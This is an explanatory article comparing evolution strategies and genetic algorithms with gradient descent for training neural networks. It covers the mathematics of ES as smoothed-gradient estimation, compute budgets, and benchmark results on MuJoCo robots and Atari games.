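# Evolution strategies and neuroevolution compared empirically with gradient descent

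## What are the methods being compared, and how does each change a network?

Neuroevolution trains artificial neural networks by variation and selection. A program makes many altered copies of a network, scores each copy on a task, and uses the scores to build the next version. Nearly all neural networks in use today are instead trained by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would change its error and then adjusts all of those numbers at once. Researchers have tried both methods on the same games, simulated robots, image collections and language tasks. They have asked which performs better and whether the two methods produce different kinds of network even when the scores are equal, which is harder to measure.

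Arguments about how powerful AI models will behave often start from biological evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced minds that care about many other things. These models are trained with gradient descent, so the arguments depend on how similar the results of the two processes are.

### Weights, loss, reward and fitness

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a screen, the joint angles of a robot or an encoded sentence. It multiplies and adds them layer by layer and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are the network's weights, written together as θ. The networks evolved to play Atari games in 2017 had about four million weights, and the language models in recent experiments have up to eight billion. The methods below change the weights but not how the network is connected.

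Training needs a measure of how well the network is doing. When the data is labelled with correct answers, that measure is a loss. Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the usual example, the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Many tasks have no such labels, because nobody can list, for instance, the right torque for each joint of a walking robot at each instant. The network then serves as a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action, and the environment returns a number called a reward, which is often zero, after each action. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy as the one that collects the greatest cumulative reward.

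Fitness is the score an evolutionary method gives to a whole network. In a game or robot task, it is normally the total reward over an episode (one complete attempt), averaged over several episodes if chance affects the result.

### Backpropagation and gradient descent

With labelled data, one training step runs as follows. The network processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), and the program computes the loss. Backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer, and obtains the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in a single sweep. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way downhill:

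θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The great economy is that one backward pass costs about as much as one or two forward passes, however many weights there are. The restriction is that calculus must apply at every stage between the weights and the loss. It does not apply to a game emulator, which offers no derivative of the final score with respect to a button press.

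### Learning from reward by gradient

Policy-gradient methods get around the emulator by making the policy random. The network outputs a probability for each possible action and the agent draws one. Once the reward is in, backpropagation finds the change of weights that would have made the chosen actions more probable, and the algorithm takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the gradient as

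∇F(θ) = E[ R(a) ∇ log p(a; θ) ]

Here a is a sequence of actions, p is its probability under the current weights, R(a) is the reward it earned, and E is an average over many attempts. The algorithm needs to differentiate only the network's probabilities. In practice, it first subtracts the expected reward from R(a). Using this difference, called the advantage, makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse ones less likely.

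Five gradient-based algorithms recur in the comparisons:

- DQN (deep Q-network) is not a policy-gradient method: it trains a network to predict the future reward of each available action and then takes the action with the highest prediction.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many agents in parallel and trains a policy together with a critic, which predicts the reward to come.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far the policy may move in one update.
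- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar limit more cheaply by clipping: once an action's probability has moved far enough from its old value, moving it further brings no gain.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard choice for language models, drops the critic, samples several answers to the same prompt, and measures each against the average of its group.

### The genetic algorithm

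Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, working at Uber AI Labs, deliberately chose about the simplest genetic algorithm (GA) that could work, to set a baseline. One generation goes like this:

1. Each of N networks plays a full episode. Its fitness is the final score. (In the first generation all N have random weights.)
2. The T best become parents and the rest disappear. This is truncation selection.
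3. The program picks a parent at random, copies it, and adds noise to every weight: θ′ = θ + σε, where ε holds one draw from a standard normal distribution per weight. It does this N − 1 times.
4. The last place goes to an unaltered copy of the best network so far, a rule known as elitism. Since one lucky episode can flatter a network, the ten top scorers play 30 more episodes each and the highest average wins the place.

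On Atari, N was 1,000, T was 20 and σ was 0.002. Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which mixes the weights of two parents, but this one did not, so each network has a single line of ancestors. The algorithm does not estimate a direction of improvement. Selection keeps or discards each copy as a whole, so a useful change to some weights can carry along harmless or slightly harmful changes to others.

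To avoid storing and sending a thousand networks of four million weights each, Such and colleagues recorded each network as the random seed for its initial weights plus a 28-bit seed for each later mutation. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so replaying the list rebuilds the network exactly. The list grows with the number of generations, not the size of the network, and for their final Atari networks it was 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the full set of weights. The method cannot compress a network trained by gradient descent, which has no such list of mutations.

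### The evolution strategy

An evolution strategy (ES), in the modern sense, keeps one central network instead of a crowd. At each iteration it draws N noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N, builds the copies θ + σεᵢ, and collects their rewards Rᵢ. It standardises the rewards into z-scores, zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, and moves the centre:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ zᵢ εᵢ

where α is the step size. It then throws the copies away. All of them count, including the bad ones, because a negative z-score pushes the centre away from that copy's noise. Strictly speaking, the update works to raise the smoothed objective, the average score of the perturbed neighbours, and not the score of the central network by itself.

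Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this version to fine-tune language models, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. The earlier version by Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI uses the same basic method, but it also replaces the rewards with their ranks, tests each noise vector ε together with its negative, −ε, and shrinks the weights slightly during training. Its populations were also far larger, around 10,000.

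In the OpenAI system, every machine has the random seeds of all the others and can regenerate their noise, so each machine only has to send its episode score, a single number, whereas gradient methods spread over many machines must send whole gradients. Qiu and colleagues use seeds to save memory. They add noise to the model one layer at a time, run it, and then subtract the same noise to restore the original. Training this way needs little more memory than running the model.

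### A small example

Suppose a network has two weights, both at zero, and σ is 1. The four noise vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the corresponding copies receive rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 2.

A GA with one survivor keeps the first copy. The new parent sits at (1, 0) and the other three copies leave no trace.

The ES uses all four copies. Their mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the z-scores are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The first copy raises the first weight. The second copy did badly in the opposite direction, so it raises that weight by the same amount. The sum is (2.83, 0). Multiplying by α/4 raises the first weight by about 0.71α and leaves the second weight unchanged.

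These rewards fit the formula R = 2 + w₁. A gradient method given that formula would calculate the slope, (1, 0), without testing any copies, and would also raise only the first weight. So all three methods move the weights in the same direction on this simple surface.

The GA and the ES give different results when the formula is curved. Suppose it is R = 4 + w₁ − 2(w₁² + w₂²). The copies still score 3, 1, 2 and 2, but the unaltered parent now scores 4, better than any of them. A GA with elitism keeps the parent as its best network, so this round brings no improvement. The ES does not use the parent's score, so it makes the same move as before, and with α = 0.5 the new centre scores about 4.10.

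In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per iteration. Partway through, the share of copies that beat their parent fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. This effect is stronger with a fixed set of problems, like the 800 they used, but it also occurs when the problems change between iterations. They also tried following only the best of the 30 noise vectors, shrunk to the length of a normal ES step. The model still improved, but clearly less than with the full average. Their explanation is that averaging preserves the part of the noise that points uphill, while the rest shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of copies.

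### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

All these reward-driven methods need randomness to discover anything new, but they add it in different places. PPO and most of its relatives use action noise, which means the weights stay fixed during an episode and the agent draws each action at random. The GA and the ES use parameter noise, which means they randomly change the weights once, before the episode starts, and the altered network then behaves consistently to the end. For example, action noise makes a simulated robot twitch at every step, while parameter noise gives it a slightly different gait.

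Such and colleagues suggest that this consistency helps exploration. The agent does the same thing each time it meets the same situation, which makes it easier to tell whether that behaviour is good. A single mutation can also change what the agent does in many situations at once, for example by making it always head upwards.

Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, add that PPO's noise starts large and usually shrinks during training, while the ES keeps its noise constant. This is a reason to expect the two methods to produce different networks. A PPO agent has to find behaviour that works despite random errors in its actions, at least early on, while an ES has to find weights that still work after being randomly changed. The contrast can be complete with language models. GRPO samples its words at random, whereas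 Qiu and colleagues have each perturbed model always pick its most probable next word, so every difference in score comes from the weights. However, some gradient methods also explore with parameter noise.

When Salimans and colleagues added noise to the parameters of DeepMind's standard Atari network, many copies in some games pressed one button whatever the screen showed. To fix this, they had to add virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of example screens. Uber's GA worked without it, so networks described as the same in a comparison can still differ slightly in design.

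Where a method adds noise also determines how it handles delayed reward. If an agent receives a single score after a thousand actions, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions has to work out which of them contributed to the score. DQN-style learning does this through its predictions of reward. In an example from Moriarty and colleagues, the predicted rewards for two successive situations are 5 and 2. The difference suggests that the first prediction is too high, so the algorithm lowers it. Over many repetitions, information about a late reward reaches the predictions for early moves.

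The GA and the ES avoid this problem because they score a set of weights, and the same weights choose every action in an episode, so the total reward can be credited to them. Salimans and colleagues point out that a policy-gradient estimate adds up one random term per action, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode, while the variance of the ES estimate does not depend on length. Gradient methods can reduce their variance by discounting distant rewards or by using a critic, but this can bias the estimate when early actions have lasting effects. To test the ES, Salimans and colleagues trained it on the game Pong with the agent choosing an action at every frame, then every second, third and fourth frame. Learning took about 100 updates each time.

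Evolution strategies use only the total reward from each episode, which doesn't record when the rewards came. This is a disadvantage when a reward directly follows the action that earned it, because a gradient method can use that timing.

### Matching the budgets

A fair comparison of these methods gives each the same budget, which can be measured in at least three ways: experience (frames or steps in the environment), computation, or wall-clock time. Such and colleagues describe all three for their Atari comparison.

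| | DQN | A3C | ES | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Forward passes | 450 million | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million |
| Backward passes | 400 million | 250 million | none | none |
| Training time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours |

DQN trained on a fifth as much experience as the other methods, yet the GA finished at least 40 times faster than DQN. But the runs used different hardware. The one-hour runs used 720 processor cores, and the four-hour GA run used one expensive desktop computer.

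The word "frame" is ambiguous because Atari programs commonly repeat each action for four frames and show the network only one of them, so a billion game frames require 250 million forward passes. A difference in counting may explain why Salimans and colleagues give A3C's budget as 320 million frames while the table lists a billion.

Comparing how much computation the methods use requires a conversion between those that run the network backwards and those that do not. Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, counted one genetic algorithm evaluation as half a pass of backpropagation through the same data. Salimans and colleagues estimated that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, which would make one evaluation equal to a third of a pass.

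The result can depend on whether the methods are given equal environment steps or equal computation. Milano and Nolfi describe a 2016 study in which TRPO beat CMA-ES, an older evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its noise, on 11 of 12 control tasks. Both methods got the same number of environment steps, but TRPO needs more computation per step. They also note that Salimans and colleagues found the two kinds of method about level when given equal computation. This only suggests that the budget matters, because the evolutionary algorithm differed too.

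Wall-clock time mostly reflects how well a method runs in parallel. The OpenAI ES took about 11 hours to teach a simulated humanoid to walk on one 18-core machine, roughly the same as gradient-based reinforcement learning, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Parallelism also affects which gradient method is fastest. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO often reached strong performance sooner than two methods that make better use of each step, because it ran 2,048 simulations in parallel. One remedy is to compare methods both after full training and at equal running time. *Signal-Adaptive Trust Regions for Gradient-Free Optimization of Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports PPO after a full 2.2 million gradient steps and also after 500,000 or 850,000, the number it could complete in the time the evolutionary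 method took.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise than any of these. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for all their ES experiments on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. That should favour reinforcement learning, but the result also depended on which GRPO implementation they used. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one implementation reached about 14% accuracy and another 28%, compared with 37% for ES.

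In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) searched for good settings for both methods, but the ranking still depended on when they stopped training. After 100 iterations, their ES scored 68.1% on chemistry questions, behind GRPO's 74.9%. After 300 iterations, it led with 76.5%.

### From wind tunnels to language models

Evolution strategies began as a way of running physical experiments. Beyer and Schwefel (2002) recount in *Evolution strategies* that in June 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin set a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow and adjusted its shape by two rules. The first was to change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. The second was to keep the new shape if it was no worse than the old one, and otherwise to go back. This procedure worked better than a gradient-style method from numerical mathematics.

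Ingo Rechenberg analysed it in his 1971 dissertation and found that progress per step falls in proportion to the number of variables, which suggests that training a network with a million weights would be slow. In the mid-1970s Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced versions with many offspring per generation, of which only the best became parents. Beyer and Schwefel compare this to animal and plant breeding. These early strategies selected survivors, as the GA does, instead of weighting every copy by its score. Dailey and colleagues trace the use of weighting to natural evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from about 2008.

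Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, used a GA to evolve the weights of a network that classified sonar images, and reported better results than with backpropagation. A year later, Kitano objected that nobcould repeat the test because they had not described their version of backpropagation, and ran a new test on small public problems. On the largest of a series of encoding tasks, with 164 weights, the GA needed about 1,950 evaluations to reduce the error to a tenth of its maximum, equivalent to about 975 passes through the data by Kitano's conversion. A fast variant of backpropagation needed seven passes. Kitano concluded that the GA could at best match backpropagation on very small networks and did far worse on larger ones.

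The revival came in 2017, when groups at OpenAI and Uber trained networks with up to millions of weights on Atari games and simulated robots. Their results were comparable to those of the gradient methods of the time. Both groups spread the copies of the network over hundreds of processor cores. Beyer and Schwefel recall that in the 1970s almost no expert expected commercial parallel computers before the end of the century.

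## Is an evolution strategy a form of gradient descent?

Whether an evolution strategy (ES) is a form of gradient descent depends mostly on σ, the size of the noise. When σ is small, an ES on average follows the true gradient of the score uphill, as gradient descent would. When σ is larger, it climbs a smoothed version of the score, whose peaks can be in different places. Genetic algorithms do no averaging, and they are linked to gradient descent under narrower conditions.

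### Deriving the estimator

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ. In symbols, the smoothed objective is

F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

The task is to find the gradient of F_σ without differentiating F. Write x for the perturbed weights θ + σε. They follow a bell curve centred on θ, with a density p(x) proportional to exp(−|x − θ|² / 2σ²), so

F_σ(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

On the right-hand side θ appears only in p. Changing θ slides the bell curve across a score surface that stays where it is. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(x)(x − θ)/σ², which equals p(x) ε/σ. Putting that back into the integral gives

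∇F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ε ] / σ

An ES estimates this expectation by averaging over N copies. Turning the rewards into z-scores hardly affects the average direction. Subtracting the mean makes no difference because the noise averages to zero, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step.

The formula uses only scores, so F can have jumps. Suppose a network scores 1 if a certain weight is above zero and 0 if it is below. The slope of F is zero on either side of the jump, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight. The smoothed score is the probability that the weight plus noise is above zero. It rises in an S-curve as the weight increases, with a slope of 0.4/σ at the jump. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used this property to train a language model that computes entirely in 8-bit integers.

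The price is noise. Dailey and colleagues work it out for z-scored rewards on a surface that is locally a plain slope. Each update moves the weights uphill by α on average, whatever the population size. It also moves them sideways, at right angles to the gradient, by about

α √((d − 1)/N)

where d is the number of weights. With four million weights and 10,000 copies, the sideways movement is 20 times the uphill movement. With seven billion weights and 30 copies it is about 15,000 times, so a single update is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient.

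Such an update can still help because most sideways directions barely affect the score. Sideways movement does harm only where the surface curves downwards, and the expected loss is proportional to the total curvature divided by the population size, N. Once N is large enough to make that loss small, adding more copies helps little. Dailey and colleagues checked this on their Sudoku model by computing 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes. The gain per update rose with N and levelled off at around 30 copies, although the updates kept getting shorter.

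According to theory for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that the difficulty of the problem matters more. For example, giving a linear model every input twice doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder.

### The case that it is gradient descent

Such and colleagues class the ES as gradient-based, alongside DQN and A3C, because it resembles finite differences, a method that estimates a slope by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in input. They built their GA as the gradient-free contrast.

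Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, proved that the resemblance becomes exact as networks grow. Write δ for the whole perturbation σε. The two estimates are

finite differences: average of δ (F(θ + δ) − F(θ)) / |δ|²

evolution strategy: average of δ F(θ + δ)

They differ in two ways. The ES does not subtract the parent's score, but the perturbations average to zero, so this difference disappears as N increases. The ES also does not divide by |δ|², the squared length of the perturbation. With two weights this matters a lot, since some random draws are several times longer than others. With d weights the length is about σ√d and its spread is only about 0.7σ, so with four million weights the length is about 2,000σ, give or take 0.7σ. Dividing every term by nearly the same number changes only the scale, which adjusting the step size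 can correct.

Raisbeck and colleagues concluded that the ES may owe its success to following the ordinary gradient, but added that the estimate the two methods share matches the true gradient only if the perturbations are small. A small σ can still produce a large perturbation when a model has many weights. With seven billion weights, the σ of 0.001 used to fine-tune language models gives a perturbation with a length of about 84.

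### The case that it climbs something else

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) argues that improving the average performance of a cloud of parameter settings is a different goal from improving the performance of a single setting.

For example, a function of one variable might have two bell-shaped hills, one with height 10 and width 0.1 and the other with height 6 and width 2. Smoothing multiplies the height of a hill of width w by w/√(w² + σ²), so narrow hills shrink much more than broad ones.

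| σ | Height of the narrow hill | Height of the broad hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 8.94 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 5.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.37 |

Above a σ of about 0.13, the best place for the centre of the cloud switches to the broad hill, even though its real peak is lower.

An ES still climbs locally, so where it ends up also depends on where it starts. If the centres of the two hills are three units apart and the ES starts on top of the narrow one, the result depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed score still has a bump at the narrow hill, and the ES stays there. At σ = 1, the bump is gone and the ES moves to the broad hill. Gradient descent on the raw score would stay on the narrow hill in both cases. Smoothing can have a much stronger effect in a network, because the shrinking factor applies once for every direction in which the hill is narrow.

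Lehman and colleagues ran the ES and finite differences on several two-weight landscapes of this kind. In one, the score rises towards the centre of a ring, but the centre is a hole where the score is zero. With σ = 0.16, the ES settled in the middle of the hole because most of its copies landed in the high-scoring area around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as finite differences did.

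Another landscape had a strip of zero reward across the path to higher scores. An ES with σ = 0.18 crossed it, but finite differences did not. With momentum, which keeps the search moving in its previous direction, finite differences crossed it too. But when there was no reward on the far side, momentum carried the search into the zero-reward area, while the ES stayed out because none of its copies had found any reward there.

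These experiments compare an ES that uses large perturbations with finite differences that use tiny ones. Raisbeck and colleagues would expect the difference to shrink if both used the same perturbations on a network with many weights, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The ES gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed gradient, while finite differences give a biased estimate of the true gradient (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022, *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The remaining question is whether the σ that people use in practice is small.

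### How small is small?

Sarkar and colleagues proved that for a wide class of scores, including some with jumps, the smoothed gradient converges to the true one if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, some of the effect of smoothing remains. If it shrinks more slowly, the smoothed gradient can grow without limit. For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the usual σ of 0.001 is about 80 times larger. This suggests that the two gradients may differ at that size, but the theorem concerns growth rates and cannot show whether they do for a particular network.

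Their analysis also shows which features of the surface cause trouble. For a cubic score with a single weight,

F_σ′ = F′ + (σ²/2) F‴

Curvature, F″, does not appear in the error of the ES's gradient estimate, because smoothing a symmetrical dome lowers it by the same amount everywhere and leaves its slope unchanged. The ES therefore still gets the right direction even when every copy scores worse than the parent. The estimate goes wrong when the curvature changes from place to place, as it does on the flank of a narrow hill.

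This helps to explain the results on language models. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies beat the parent, but Dailey and colleagues found steady progress when none did. To test whether the scores of these worse copies still carried information about the local slope, Dailey and colleagues tried 300 random directions at several distances each, corresponding to σ between 0.0001 and 0.002. Directions that did relatively well at one distance mostly did relatively well at the others, though the correlation was weaker between distances that were further apart.

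When σ was reduced to 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies did beat the parent, but the model learned much less. The score is jagged at very fine scales, and with small perturbations this jaggedness obscures the slope. The best σ is therefore a compromise between jaggedness and curvature. Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent. That seems too strong, since the average update in their own mathematical model points in the direction of the gradient. More direct evidence comes from researchers at Uber, who compared ES updates with true gradients in smaller networks on handwritten digits.

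### Selection without averaging

A method that only keeps or rejects mutations can also follow the gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied the simplest case, a single network with no population. Each step adds random noise of scale σ to every weight and measures the change in the loss, ΔU. If the loss has not risen, the method keeps the mutation. If it has risen, the method keeps the mutation with probability exp(−β ΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. This is the Metropolis rule, and a larger β makes it less likely to keep a mutation that raises the loss.

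For very small mutations, the average movement per step is

−(βσ²/2) ∇U when β is finite

−(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/|∇U| when the rule never accepts a worse network

The first is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The second goes in the same direction, but its steps have the same average length on steep and gentle slopes. In the strict case, this is because about half of all small mutations point downhill, and the rule keeps those. Their downhill parts average 0.4σ per attempt, and their sideways parts average to zero.

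Whitelam and colleagues tested this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 evolved runs closely followed a single run of gradient descent, although the largest weights differed somewhat. The match also held for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights.

They infer that the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore generalise equally well. But gradient descent matches the average of many runs, and anyone who trains a network by mutation gets only one. When they set β to 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent. Smaller mutations reduce the scatter between runs but take more steps to cover the same distance.

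The result holds only if mutations are small enough, a threshold not known in advance, and if the loss depends only on the weights, with no randomness. The proof does not cover populations whose members compete or exchange weights, or mutations that change how the network is connected. It therefore excludes GAs with crossover and, strictly speaking, Uber's GA, which ranked 1,000 networks against each other on games with random starts. Whitelam and colleagues still see a connection to GAs. Their separate runs scatter around the gradient-descent result, so some must be ahead of it, and a GA can select those.

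Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, extend the link to methods that test many mutations and keep the best, among which they count Uber's GA. Their proof needs an infinite population and vanishingly small steps. Among all points at a tiny fixed distance from the current one, the best lies in the direction of the gradient, and an infinite population will find it. A real population will not, because with 100 weights only about one random direction in 10³¹ comes within 30 degrees of the gradient.

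Kucharavy and colleagues reply that a mutation can be useful without being close to the gradient. They also argue that averaging mutations is likely to hurt, because the mutations that improved their network were almost perpendicular to one another. This does not follow. In a large network, each helpful mutation is a small step uphill plus a very long step sideways, so any two will be nearly perpendicular, but averaging them still preserves the uphill step they share. On the Sudoku task, averaging 30 perturbations worked better than following the best one.

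### What the theory predicts

An ES and gradient descent should climb the same hills and reach similar scores when both work on the same score, the surface changes little over the length of a perturbation, and there are enough copies to keep the sideways movement harmless.

An ES and gradient descent can behave differently where good solutions are fragile. An ES with a sizeable σ should avoid networks that fail when their weights shift slightly. Lehman and colleagues tested this prediction with simulated walking robots. Such an ES should also cross some gaps in the fitness landscape that stop a method with only local information. A GA can also favour robust networks if its mutation rate is high and it does not protect its best network from mutation, but Uber's GA did protect its best network.

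Salimans and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning also smooth the score, but they add noise to the actions, while an ES adds it to the parameters. PPO and an ES can therefore optimize different objectives even if each follows its own gradient perfectly.

The largest difference between an ES and gradient descent should be in the weights. Plain gradient descent does not move the weights in directions that leave its training score unchanged. An ES moves them at random in every direction, and on a large model nearly all of its movement is in directions that do not affect the score. Any effects of this drift would appear only on tasks that the training did not include.

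## Which does better on game and robot-control benchmarks?

Neither evolutionary nor gradient-based methods do better on every benchmark. On simulated robots, gradient-based methods have usually needed less experience to reach a given score, but evolutionary methods have often finished sooner because they are easy to run in parallel on many processors. On Atari, each beat the other by a wide margin on some games. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because random search and very simple controllers also did well on several of the same tasks.

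### Walking robots

Most robot benchmarks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a humanoid. At each step, the network receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds, then sets the torques. The reward is mainly for moving forward.

Gradient descent clearly won the first large comparison. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) scored each method by its average reward throughout training, which favours methods that learn quickly. TRPO beat CMA-ES on all 11 basic and walking tasks where CMA-ES produced a score. On the twelfth, a full humanoid, CMA-ES ran out of memory because it has to store a number for every pair of weights. Most of the gaps were large. On the hopper, TRPO averaged 1,183 and CMA-ES 20, compared with 8 for a random policy.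 On a simplified humanoid, CMA-ES averaged 29, worse than the random policy's 42.

Some of this weakness was specific to CMA-ES. Duan and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, a simpler evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best copies and centres the next round on their average. It almost matched TRPO at balancing a pole on a cart (4,815 against 4,870) but scored far lower on the half-cheetah (330 against 1,914).

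A year later, Salimans and colleagues got much closer to TRPO with an ES that uses one fixed noise scale for all weights. They used both methods to train the same small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They ran TRPO for five million steps and measured how many steps the ES needed to reach the same score, averaging over six runs. The ES needed 0.3 times as many steps on a swimming robot and 0.6 times as many on the half-cheetah, but 6.9 times as many on the hopper and 7.9 times as many on the walker.

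The result also depends on the target score. On the walker, the ES reached a quarter of TRPO's final score in less than half the steps TRPO took, but needed almost six times as many steps as TRPO to reach half of it. On the hopper and the swimmer, Salimans and colleagues also helped the ES by dividing each action into ten fixed levels to encourage exploration.

The GA did much worse on robot control. Such and colleagues tested it on the humanoid task that the OpenAI ES had solved, using a network of about 167,000 weights. The GA took about 1,500 generations to pass 6,000 points, the usual mark for a solved task, while the ES took about 100. The GA tested about 12,500 networks per generation for five episodes each, or more than 90 million episodes in total. Its final score was slightly lower than the ES's.

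Such and colleagues could not explain this, since GAs had done well on robot tasks before. One plausible reason is that the GA does no averaging, so harmful random changes stay in the weights, and walking depends on many weights working together.

### Atari

Salimans and colleagues trained their ES on 51 Atari games, using the same settings for every game, and compared it with published scores for A3C after one day of training. The ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed between 3 and 10 times as much data as A3C to match A3C's final performance.

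The two methods' scores were far apart on some games, which the count of wins doesn't show. On Kangaroo, the ES scored 11,200 and A3C scored 106. A3C did better on Breakout, with 552 to the ES's 9.5, and on Q\*bert, with 13,752 to 148.

The count also slightly favours the ES. Such and colleagues point out that the published A3C scores come from episodes that begin at positions taken from human play, which also tests how well a network generalises. The ES started from the normal opening of the game after a short random delay. Salimans and colleagues also trained A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel agents update at the same time, and tested it in the same way as the ES. A2C scored higher on more than half of the 50 games they list, and the ES scored higher on about 20.

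Such and colleagues then added their GA and a random search to the comparison, using 13 games. In Skiing, a score closer to zero is better.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | GA | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 263 | 143 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 714 | 649 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,661 | 1,307 |
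| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 76,273 | 26,371 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 | 36 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 476 | 431 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −6,502 | −7,679 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 6,180 | 2,538 |

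Of the 13 games, DQN, the ES and the GA each scored best on three, and A3C on four. The GA beat each of the other three algorithms on six games. It was still improving when its run ended at one billion frames. With six billion frames, its score rose on every game, and it beat DQN and A3C on seven games each and the ES on eight.

A result this even is weak evidence. Such and colleagues chose five of the games because the ES did well on them and four because it did badly, so the 13 are not a fair sample of Atari. They chose the GA's settings by trying 36 combinations on six of the same 13 games. DQN had only a fifth as many frames as the other methods. They used the original DQN, rather than an improved version called Rainbow that already existed, because their GA was also basic.

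Training time also affects the comparison. The A3C scores in this table come from about four days of training, while Salimans and colleagues used scores from one day. On Asterix, A3C scored 6,723 points after one day and 22,140 after about four.

The OpenAI ES of Salimans and colleagues approximates a gradient. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) asked whether its success depended on doing so. They tested a canonical ES, a design from the 1970s. At each step, it makes 798 altered copies of the network, keeps the best 50, and replaces the original with a weighted average of those 50 in which higher-ranked copies count more. They trained this ES and their own version of the OpenAI ES three times on each of eight games, using a network of 1.7 million weights.

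After the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, they ranked each method's three runs on each game and compared runs of the same rank. The canonical ES was significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs and worse in 7, with 8 ties. So ignoring the bad copies does little harm to the ES's performance.

Luck also had a large effect on single runs in their experiments. Three runs of the canonical ES on Q\*bert ended at about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, the first because it had found a bug in the game. On Pong, where the maximum is 21, it scored 21, 11 and −10, while the OpenAI ES scored 21 every time. The significance tests compared 30 episodes from one trained network with 30 from another, so they show that two networks differ, which is weaker than showing that two methods do. Most of the Atari scores above come from a handful of runs per game, so small differences between methods are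 very weak evidence that one is better.

### What random search shows about the benchmarks

The last column of the table comes from a search with no learning. Such and colleagues generated networks with random weights, let each one play, and kept the best. Using about as many frames as the GA, this search beat DQN on 3 of the 13 games, the ES on 3 and A3C on 6.

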